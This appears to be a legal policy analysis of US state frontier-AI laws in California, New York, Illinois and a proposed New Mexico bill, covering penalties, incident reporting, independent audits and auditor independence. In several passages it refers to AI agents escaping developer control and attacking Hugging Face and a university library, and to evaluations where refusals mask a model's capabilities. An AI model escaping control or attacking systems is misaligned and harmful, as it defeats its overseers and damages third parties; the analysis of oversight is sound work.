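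Smaller developers are exempt from the penalties, although they too must report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore train a frontier model, hide a loss of control that killed someone and owe no civil penalty under any of these clauses. The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can stay outside the clauses for months after its revenue passes $500 million.

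Retaliation against whistleblowers isn't on the penalty lists either. In California, employees can enforce their protections themselves but can obtain only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Illinois amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the frontier law, not just those who work on incident risk. Other people have no claim under these statutes, so a company whose servers were damaged by an AI agent would have to sue under some other law.

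In New York and Illinois, a state agency can also penalize one kind of breach without the attorney general. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners, its offices in the state and people whom officials can contact. If it doesn't file, or files false information, the agency can hold a hearing and impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, which comes to $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees. Neither law makes filing depend on whether the model is safe, so the requirement only loosely resembles a license.

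### When Illinois incident reports become due

Commentators disagree about when developers must start reporting incidents to Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to give 1 January 2028, while a handout from Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to report incidents from 1 January 2027. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives that date as the effective date of the whole Act. The text from the Illinois General Assembly postpones the framework and audit requirements to 2028 but sets no later date for incident reports. The reporting duty also applies to smaller frontier developers, which don't need a framework, so it can't depend on frameworks being in place. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* likewise gives 2028 for the framework and the audit but no separate date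 for incident reports.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also has no delayed start date. The Illinois attorney general can therefore sue a large developer from the start of 2027 for hiding a critical safety incident or misrepresenting its risks, but cannot sue over a missing framework or audit until 2028.

The start date for Illinois's transparency reports is less clear. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028, although the statute sets no such date. The statute probably requires developers to publish the basic facts about a new model from 2027. Large developers must also summarize risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, but Illinois doesn't require those frameworks until 2028. The gap may not matter much in practice, because California already requires the same companies to publish both the basic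 facts and the summaries.

### Counting violations

None of the three penalty clauses defines a violation, so courts will have to decide what counts as one. The wording suggests that each missing document, unreported incident or misleading statement is a separate violation.

A long delay, such as publishing a framework 200 days late, would probably count as one violation rather than one for each day. Legislators in New York and Illinois wrote "for each day" when they wanted a penalty to grow with time, as with the disclosure statements, but they didn't write it in the main penalty clauses.

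The size of the audience probably doesn't matter either. New Mexico's two cases against Meta produced enormous totals because the child-safety jury counted teenagers who might have been affected and the privacy jury counted people who might have seen a statement. But the frontier laws forbid a developer to make a misleading statement, whether or not anybody reads it. An attorney general could still ask a court to count readers, but little in the text supports that.

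Breaches of a framework are the hardest to count. Suppose a framework promises to isolate every dangerous test, and the developer fails to isolate 80 of them. If a court saw one faulty policy, California's maximum would be $1 million. If it saw 80 separate breaches, the maximum would be $80 million in California, and in New York or Illinois it would be:

$1 million + (79 × $3 million) = $238 million.

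California could get $400,000 under its Unfair Competition Law by counting 80 losses of control as violations by each of two OpenAI entities. Even the California figure under its frontier law is 200 times that. The frontier laws are so much better suited to punishing what happens inside a laboratory, as long as the developer promised to prevent it.

New York and Illinois will also have to settle what counts as a "subsequent" violation, which neither statute specifies. Suppose a developer ignores its framework, misses the deadline for reporting the resulting incident and then falsely says that it followed the framework. If each later breach is a subsequent violation, the maximum penalty in each state is $7 million. If the higher ceiling applies only after a court has already penalized the company once, the maximum is $3 million. Under the first reading, the same three breaches could cost the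 developer $17 million across California, New York and Illinois once all the relevant duties are in force.

### Are the ceilings too low?

The penalty clauses cover only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue and a $3 million penalty is about 0.6%. Either would be negligible for the largest companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or about $3 million every four and a half minutes.

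A penalty is better measured against what the company gains from a breach than against its revenue. Suppose a framework requires a month of testing before release, and the new model will bring in $50 million a month. If the company skips the tests, it collects that money a month earlier. A $3 million penalty would not make the tests financially worthwhile even if it were certain, and the state may never discover the breach. Separately from the penalty, the company might still worry about its reputation or about a judgment helping other plaintiffs.

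Legislators considered larger sums and retreated from them. An analysis by the California Legislature records that amendments to SB 53 reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. The same amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and added the good-faith defense. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the change cut both ceilings by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. (Some commentary hasn't caught up with the rewrite. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still give New York a threshold of 100 casualties,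 where the amended Act says more than 50.)

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could have been as high as $100 million. But the state could have collected that penalty only for violations that caused certain harms or posed an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 also allows penalties when a required document is missing.

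Illinois's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, doesn't seem to think the current penalties are final. At the signing ceremony in July 2026, he said "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called the law "a beginning step", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, has complained about the penalty of $5,000 per violation under his state's consumer law. It led to a $375 million verdict against Meta, 125 times the size of a single $3 million penalty, but Torrez told reporters that the verdict was not enough by itself to change how corporations behave, Source NM reported.

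There is a reasonable case for modest penalties, based on the purpose of these laws. In SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, the legislature declared its intent to create more transparency. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If the aim is to get information from companies that know more than the state does, a penalty needs to make withholding information more expensive than filing it, but doesn't need to match the damage from a disaster.

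Large penalties could also make developers' frameworks less informative. Because a developer writes the framework that the state later enforces, each specific promise creates a possible violation. If breaking a promise cost $500 million, the company's lawyers would have a strong reason to replace "within an hour" with "as appropriate". New York's legislators noted in the RAISE Act that the major developers had already started publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law could end up making existing frameworks vaguer.

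Agreed standards are also missing. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected to the Illinois audit rule because private companies would have to make highly subjective judgments about safety without clear national standards. The objection also applies to penalties, since a court has few benchmarks for deciding whether a company managed a new kind of risk badly enough to deserve a nine-figure penalty. The modest penalty ceilings probably helped politically, too. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and the state's House passed it unanimously.

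These arguments are strong when a framework turns out to be incomplete or a judgment call goes wrong, but weak when a company knowingly conceals an incident. Whether the company reported on time is a fairly objective question, and a lack of standards doesn't excuse its silence. All three laws nevertheless set the same maximum penalty for concealment as for a defective document. A higher maximum for deliberate concealment would deter the worst conduct without giving developers much reason to weaken their frameworks.

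### New Mexico's announced bill

Torrez and state representative Linda Serrato, a Democrat from Santa Fe, announced the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Safety and Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. They plan to introduce it in the legislative session that starts in January 2027. It is separate from their plan to raise consumer-law penalties to $50,000 per violation, and from a third proposal, the Online Safety and Accountability Act, which would cover children's content and companion chatbots.

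No draft seems to be public yet. What follows comes from KANW's *New Mexico attorney general and state lawmaker announce push to rein in*, an account of the news conference, and Torrez said there that the plan would probably change. As announced, it has six main parts:

- a new Office of Online Safety Monitor inside the New Mexico Department of Justice, which Torrez heads, to enforce the law against large AI companies;
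- a duty to send that office a risk assessment 30 days before starting to train a frontier model;
- a duty to report a loss of control within 24 hours;
- a duty on data-center owners in New Mexico to alert the state to "anomalous" use by their AI customers;
- civil penalties for companies that break the new rules;
- repayment of what the state spends responding to a critical safety incident that an AI company caused.

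The account doesn't mention independent audits, penalty amounts or parens patriae suits, in which a state sues on behalf of its residents. Readers can't confirm whether the bill will provide for audits or such suits until Torrez and Serrato publish its text.

The risk assessment would come much earlier than anything in the three enacted laws, which tie their public reports to a model's release. An early filing could have been useful in 2026, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from experimental models in testing. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training begins, so the assessment would partly be a forecast and would also have to describe precautions to be of much use.

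KANW's phrase "training exercise" also needs a definition, because developers train a model in stages and often adjust it afterwards. If every round of training counted, a company might constantly be waiting out a 30-day period, but if only the first run counted, the state could miss the later stages in which a model learns to act as an agent. The announcement would require developers only to submit an assessment, and nothing in it would let the new office stop them from starting once the 30 days had passed.

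The enacted laws usually don't require a report when a loss of control hurts nobody, as with the attempts on the University of New Mexico's digital library. The announced reporting duty would cover such incidents. Under it, Torrez could have heard about the attempts within a day of the company discovering them, instead of reading about them four months later. Serrato said that quick reports would help prevent further damage and that the state should penalize companies for waiting. But even a 24-hour deadline doesn't help until the developer knows that its agents have escaped.

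KANW describes the bill's reporting duty in terms of a loss of control, but its cost recovery in terms of a "critical safety incident". If New Mexico copied the definition of that second term from California or New York, whose laws Torrez and Serrato say their bill resembles, OpenAI would have to report an attack like the one on the university but might not have to repay what the state spent on it. To require both reporting and repayment, the legislature would have to write a broader definition than any of the three enacted laws uses.

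The data-center duty would give the state a source of information other than the developer. California tried something similar in SB 1047. A draft of that bill in LegiPlex required operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers intended to use them to deploy a covered model. New Mexico would instead ask data-center owners to watch for strange behavior once a customer is using the machines. An owner may see a sudden surge in outgoing traffic, but it usually can't see what a customer's model is doing, and heavy or irregular use is normal in AI work. The duty would also reach only data centers in New Mexico, so it would not have covered the agents that probed the university's library if they were running in another state.

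### Prosecutor or regulator

The New Mexico plan would also give the attorney general the role of a regulator, who receives regular filings and may write rules that fill in the statute. The enacted laws mostly keep attorneys general in the role of a prosecutor, who waits for evidence of a breach and then goes to court. Some bills would have them do both jobs.

| | Status | Incident reports go to | General power to make rules | Seeks main penalties |
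|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted | Office of Emergency Services | None | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The same office | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Emergency management agency and attorney general | None | Attorney general |
| Illinois HB 4705 | Filed bill | Attorney general | Attorney general | Not stated in the synopsis |
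| New Mexico proposal | Announced | Probably the new office in the attorney general's department | Not announced | Attorney general's department |

New York separates the roles most clearly. The office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk. It must consider passing them to the attorney general, but it can decide not to. The office can also adopt rules, including extra reporting requirements on what happens after an incident. If those rules required a new document, the attorney general could probably seek a penalty from a large developer that failed to supply it.

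California's attorney general doesn't directly receive incident reports but does hear from whistleblowing employees. ZwillGen notes that from 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymized information about their disclosures.

Of the enacted laws, Illinois's gives the attorney general the most information. The attorney general's office will receive incident reports at the same time as the emergency management agency and must review them. It will also get redacted audit reports and can take calls from a developer's employees on its Workplace Rights Hotline. Penalties go into a fund for the attorney general's compliance projects. But the emergency management agency runs the filing system, and the Act gives the attorney general no power to write rules.

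Illinois's *HB4705* would, according to its synopsis, have the attorney general make rules and set up a system for incident reports from large frontier developers, large chatbot providers and the public. California's SB 1047 gave the attorney general a larger role as legislators revised it. The earlier LegiPlex draft sent incident reports to a new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology and left the attorney general to collect penalties. The version that Newsom vetoed had dropped the division and sent the reports to the attorney general, but left rule-making to another part of the state government.

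An attorney general who receives incident reports directly can act sooner, without depending on another agency to recognize a possible violation and pass it on. But companies may tell a prosecutor less. American aviation deals with this problem by having pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports with the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that could punish them. Illinois exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but its Act doesn't stop the attorney general from using a developer's report as evidence against it. A sensible lawyer would advise the developer to report only the minimum, and the Act requires little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

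Attorneys general also probably have few staff who can judge whether a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities were any good, though plenty can tell whether a report arrived late. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and that money could pay for specialists at the agencies that run them. New Mexico's announcement doesn't say who would pay for its new office, which would have 30 days to make sense of each risk assessment before training began.

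The same department might also decide the penalties. KANW reports that it could "impose" them, though that may be a reporter's shorthand for suing. If the bill does let the department impose penalties without suing, New Mexico's attorney general would have a power that none of the three enacted frontier laws gives an attorney general, since their main penalties all require a lawsuit. Companies would then want at least the notice and hearing that New York and Illinois already provide before collecting their $1,000-a-day penalties.

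## Independent audits of developers' safety practices and risk reports

Before penalizing a developer for ignoring its safety plan, an attorney general has to find out that it did, and under the frontier laws most of that information comes from the developer. Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, every large frontier developer there must hire an independent auditor each year. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire them, and New York neither regulates auditors nor requires audits.

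### What an auditor might check

"Audit" can mean at least three things. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer followed its own frontier AI framework. In an accuracy review, the outsider checks whether the developer's risk report is true. In a model evaluation, the outsider tests what the model can do.

A developer could pass a compliance audit and still fail an accuracy review. Suppose its framework promises that before each release, staff will ask the new model 200 expert questions about biological weapons, add safeguards if it gets more than 20% right, and obtain an executive's approval. The model gets 15 right, or 7.5%, and the executive approves the release, so the developer has kept its promises. But the model refused to answer 150 questions and got 30% of the other 50 right. A risk report that gave only the 7.5% figure would be misleading, because users often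 find ways around a model's refusals.

Even an honest report of both figures would not show how many of the 150 refused questions the model could have answered. To find out, an evaluator would need to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and might find that it can answer 90 of the 200 questions.

Attorneys general have already asked for model evaluations. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. They wanted independent auditors to test the models for these faults. They also wanted the companies to let outside researchers evaluate models before release and publish the results without company approval. The letter concerned conversations with users, not catastrophic risk, and the companies were free to refuse.

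### The Illinois audit, step by step

The audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The General Assembly's text sets a date for hiring the auditor but no deadline for finishing the audit. The framework requirement starts on the same day, so an auditor who began work that January would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first informative reports may not reach the state until 2029.

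The developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the work but can't make the payment depend on the results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells consulting services to the developer would qualify. It also doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same firm.

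The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and misleading statements. Latham & Watkins describes the audit as covering the whole Act, but the duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor could give a favorable report on a developer that never told Illinois about an incident. The gap may be smaller in practice, because a framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents. If the developer promises in its framework to notify the authorities and then doesn't, it has also broken the framework, and the auditor should notice.

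Because the law bans misleading statements, an audit includes some review of accuracy. An auditor who found the 7.5% figure and the 150 refusals would have to consider whether the developer had misled the public about catastrophic risk. But the good-faith defense applies to this ban too, so a developer could publish an inaccurate risk report without breaking the law.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. It isn't clear that "materials" include the model itself. The Act doesn't require the auditor to run tests, and a developer could argue that a compliance check doesn't need them. For security, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents.

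The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer "substantially complied" with the requirements;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and any recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out its safety duties and given them enough authority;
- the methods of the audit and the kind of information that the auditor reviewed;
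- the names of the people who worked on it, any conflicts of interest they had, and how the firm manages such conflicts;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act doesn't define substantial compliance. Suppose a developer promises to review every alert about its agents within an hour and does so for 95% of them. An auditor who counts alerts might pass the developer, but one who considers the consequences might not if one of the late alerts was about an agent that had escaped. The attorney general doesn't have to accept either view, because the penalty clause applies to a failure to follow the framework and doesn't contain the word "substantially". But the auditor only has to describe *material* deviations, so the attorney general may never hear about a failure that the auditor thought was minor.

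Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself. It can remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

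### Can the attorney general get the full report?

The audit provisions give the attorney general access "upon request" to a redacted version of the report, which the developer must send anyway. They don't give the office a direct right to the unredacted report.

Elsewhere, however, the Act exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit reports, auditor's notes and work papers that the attorney general holds. Those exemptions would be unnecessary if the office could never obtain the documents. The office can also use its older powers to subpoena documents under the Illinois Consumer Fraud Act and, once the state has sued, to demand relevant evidence from the other side.

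A developer might reply that the legislature decided the attorney general should see only a redacted copy. That argument seems weak, since the right to redact applies to documents that the developer publishes, not documents that an investigator demands. The attorney general would probably win, but the dispute could take months. The office would also have to suspect a violation, or at least see a reason to investigate, before reading the pages most likely to reveal one. If the developer didn't let the auditor take notes, there may be few work papers to subpoena.

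SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have avoided this problem. It would have required annual audits from 2026 and a published report with redactions, as Illinois does, but the developer would have had to give the attorney general the unredacted report on request. It would also have forbidden auditors to knowingly misrepresent anything material in their reports. Auditors who did so could have faced civil penalties, whereas Illinois's penalty clause applies only to developers.

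### How California and New York dropped their audits

In 2025, the lawmakers behind California's SB 53 tried again to require independent audits, this time with a much later start date of 2030. The sponsors removed the requirement from the draft that September to address opponents' concerns, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

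New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. An early draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. The version they passed still required developers to record their tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, which would have helped any auditor a developer chose to hire. After the 2026 rewrite, New York's Act, like California's, requires a large developer only to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards.

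Attorneys general in these states can still obtain an audit by settling a case. When Target settled with 47 states and the District of Columbia in 2017 over the theft of customers' payment data, it agreed to have an independent expert assess its security. California could ask for a similar term in its suit against OpenAI and negotiate over matters that Illinois's law leaves to the developer, such as who chooses the auditor and who reads the full report. But settlements would cover only companies that a state has already accused of wrongdoing.

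### What California enacted in September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the state couldn't expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. However, neither law requires frontier developers to submit to an outside audit. SB 813 expressly doesn't require a company to be audited before developing or operating an AI system in California, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

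AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", which means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This definition fits a compliance audit much better than a test of a model's abilities.

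The rules on independence in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, are more detailed than Illinois's.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a large frontier developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
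| Auditing one's own work | Not addressed | Forbidden |
| Staff who recently worked for the developer | Not addressed | Can't audit matters they had a material part in during the past 12 months |
| Auditor's records | Developer may restrict copying and retention | Auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least 10 years |
| Who must receive the report? | The developer, the public and two state offices, with redactions for all but the developer | The developer |

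An auditor doing one audit for both states would have to reconcile their rules on records, because Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor to keep documents that California requires registered auditors to retain. The auditor and developer would probably agree to store the documents on the developer's premises, which would leave the developer in control of any evidence against it.

California's rules have gaps too. The final version of AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company only while they are auditing it. An earlier draft barred them from taking such a job within 12 months of the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from the independence rules if they follow their own profession's.

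The attorney general has a small role under AB 1405. If a registered auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting violations to the attorney general or punish them for doing so. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to send the attorney general an audit report.

SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier. The agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations, which must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing ways to measure them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of an earlier draft, called them "effectively super-auditors" who could judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. They can charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on their findings. The agency can suspend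 them for reasons including conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up their implementation. The agency must now publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, gives both 1 May and 1 December for the registry. In the order, Newsom also asked a panel of experts whether California should go further.

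The panel responded on 18 November by recommending that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). This would add model evaluations to compliance checks and begin before release. The legislature would have to pass a new law to make any of these recommendations mandatory.

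### What an attorney general could do with a report

An auditor's report could save an attorney general much of the work of an investigation. Each material deviation in the report is a possible violation that a specialist has already found and explained. A court might not accept the report by itself as proof, but the state would know whom to call as witnesses, because an Illinois report must list everyone who worked on it.

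The report also helps establish what the developer knew, and when. Suppose an auditor tells a company in March that its staff are ignoring a third of the alerts about its agents, and in June the company announces that it follows its framework in full. The company would have trouble claiming that it made the statement in good faith. The report could also help under consumer-protection law, especially in states like New Mexico, which can collect penalties only for willful violations.

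The Illinois attorney general can easily penalize a developer that skips the audit or doesn't publish the report, because proving that a document is missing takes no technical expertise.

Annual audits are a slow way to discover emergencies. An audit in the autumn of 2026 would only have helped explain how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July. An audit that spring might have been more useful, because an auditor who looked at how staff handled alerts could have found the problem California now alleges in time to fix it.

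As with incident reports, the prospect of a lawsuit may make people less open. An auditor who wants to be rehired by the developer may also describe a serious failure as an opportunity for improvement. Illinois reduces the problem a little by letting developers redact the public version, but redactions also hide useful information from the attorney general.

### Could a clean report protect a developer?

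Under an early draft of SB 813, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to the drafts summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That presumption would have made certification very valuable to developers, but legislators dropped both it and the attorney general's role.

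In the enacted version, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it calls the phrase unclear. A plaintiff could also use the audit against the developer, for instance if the auditor had warned about the flaw that caused the harm. The clause covers only suits alleging that an AI system caused harm, so it probably wouldn't apply when the attorney general seeks a penalty under SB 53 for a missing document or a misleading statement.

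Illinois's law gives audited developers no special protection, but a clean report would still help them. A developer that said it followed its framework could cite the report as its reason for believing so, which would support the good-faith defense. It could also use the report to argue that the violation wasn't severe and that the penalty should be smaller. Both arguments would fail if the developer had misled the auditor, and they would be weak if it had withheld relevant records.

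Facebook's experience with the FTC suggests that a clean report can delay the discovery of a problem but doesn't protect the company once the facts come out. To settle privacy charges in 2011, Facebook agreed to have an outside professional assess its privacy program every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC examined the two years to February 2017 and concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica held data taken from its users, but the public didn't find out how much until journalists reported it in 2018.

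The FTC obtained a $5 billion penalty in 2019 despite the favorable assessment, but years of such assessments had given it little reason to investigate further. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray criticized these assessments for relying heavily on companies' own claims. The 2019 order therefore required Facebook's assessor to gather and test its own evidence instead of relying primarily on management's claims. It also let the FTC approve and remove the assessor. Illinois gives its attorney general neither power, and its requirement to follow accepted auditing practice is much vaguer than a ban on relying primarily on management's claims.

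### The developer pays the auditor

Critics of audits worry, with good reason, that an auditor may lose a customer by being too strict when the company being audited pays for the audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and another $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

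AI evaluators feel the same pressure even when they are nonprofits. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation organization METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to run a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news story reposted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. This doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong, but an investigator without the credits would have had to find the money elsewhere or read far fewer of the agents' records. A rule against financial interests doesn't clearly cover free access to a developer's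 product.

There is unusually strong evidence that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

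The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to measure again than the quality of a company's safety decisions. Still, the result supports the California panel's suggestion that the state consider assigning auditors itself. CalMatters reports that suggestion along with a proposal to license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence.

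Financial auditing offers a less drastic remedy. After Enron, Congress still let companies choose and pay their auditors, but it limited the other services auditors could sell them and created a board to inspect the auditors' work. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with those in countries that barred them. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to report weaknesses in a company's controls and to warn that it might fail.

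But inspection hasn't made auditors reliable. In 2023 the board found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these are established firms that follow detailed standards and know they may be inspected. The first frontier AI auditors in Illinois will have none of those advantages, and no one in the state has the job of checking them. California's agency can investigate complaints about auditors, but that is not a substitute for inspecting their work.

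### Expertise, standards and secrets

Few firms can do this work. Accountants usually don't know how to judge a test for dangerous capabilities, and AI safety researchers tend not to know how to audit. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's requirements to shrink the pool of qualified candidates significantly in the short term and advises developers to start looking for auditors now. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen the organizations that evaluate AI systems.

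The shortage of auditors matters less because there are also few large frontier developers. If ten companies qualified in 2028, Illinois would need ten audits a year, and an accounting firm could hire or contract with safety researchers to form a suitable team. Independence is a harder problem because the field is small, and many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for one of the developers or hope to.

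Opponents also argue that there are no settled standards to audit against. A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" for this reason and warned that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of uneven quality, according to Citizen Portal, which covers government meetings. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI, however, supported both bills.

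How much this objection matters depends on what the auditor is checking. In a compliance audit, the developer's own framework supplies the standard. If the developer promises to review alerts within an hour, an auditor can check when each alert was raised and when it was reviewed. Competent auditors are more likely to disagree about vaguer promises. An accuracy review or a model evaluation also needs some agreement about which tests count and how to treat refusals.

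Financial auditing also began without settled standards. In 1933 Congress started requiring audited accounts from companies that sold securities to the public. In 1938 investigators discovered that much of the inventory of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist, and that its auditors had never physically checked it. The profession then made checking inventory a normal part of an audit, and in 1948 it approved its first general auditing standards. The early audits were useful, but investors who trusted them completely could lose a lot of money. Under SB 813, California will try to develop standards for AI more deliberately, through working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

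The last objection is that an audit could expose secrets. An auditor may see how a company protects its model weights or how someone got dangerous information out of a model, and a thief could find a small auditing firm easier to attack than OpenAI. Illinois lets the developer control how the auditor handles materials and keeps the full report out of public records. These protections are sensible, but a developer could use its control over materials to make an audit nearly impossible, for example by letting the auditor read thousands of pages in a locked room without taking notes. The Act limits the developer to rules that protect specific interests, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, but doesn't give the auditor a way to challenge a rule that goes too far. The auditor's best response would be to describe the restrictions in the report's methods section, where the attorney general could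 read about them unless the developer redacted that section.

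## Recovering what the state spends on an incident

An audit might explain how an AI agent escaped control, but the public bodies it attacked would still have to pay for their own investigations and repairs. None of the three enacted frontier laws lets them recover those costs from the developer. New Mexico's announced bill would let them do so after a "critical safety incident", reversing an old rule of American law that a government generally can't charge a wrongdoer for ordinary public services.

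### What counts as a response cost

Response costs are what public bodies spend on investigating and containing an incident and repairing the damage. They might include a technician's hours reading server logs, an outside security firm's fee or overtime for emergency staff. These costs can exceed the civil penalties, which the frontier laws cap. If cleaning up after an attack cost Illinois $20 million, the penalty for a first violation of its frontier law would still be at most $1 million.

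Damages for harm to state property cover the property's lost value, such as the price of a ruined server, whereas response costs would include the work of finding out whether anything was ruined. Restitution goes to residents who lost money, not to the agency that helped them.

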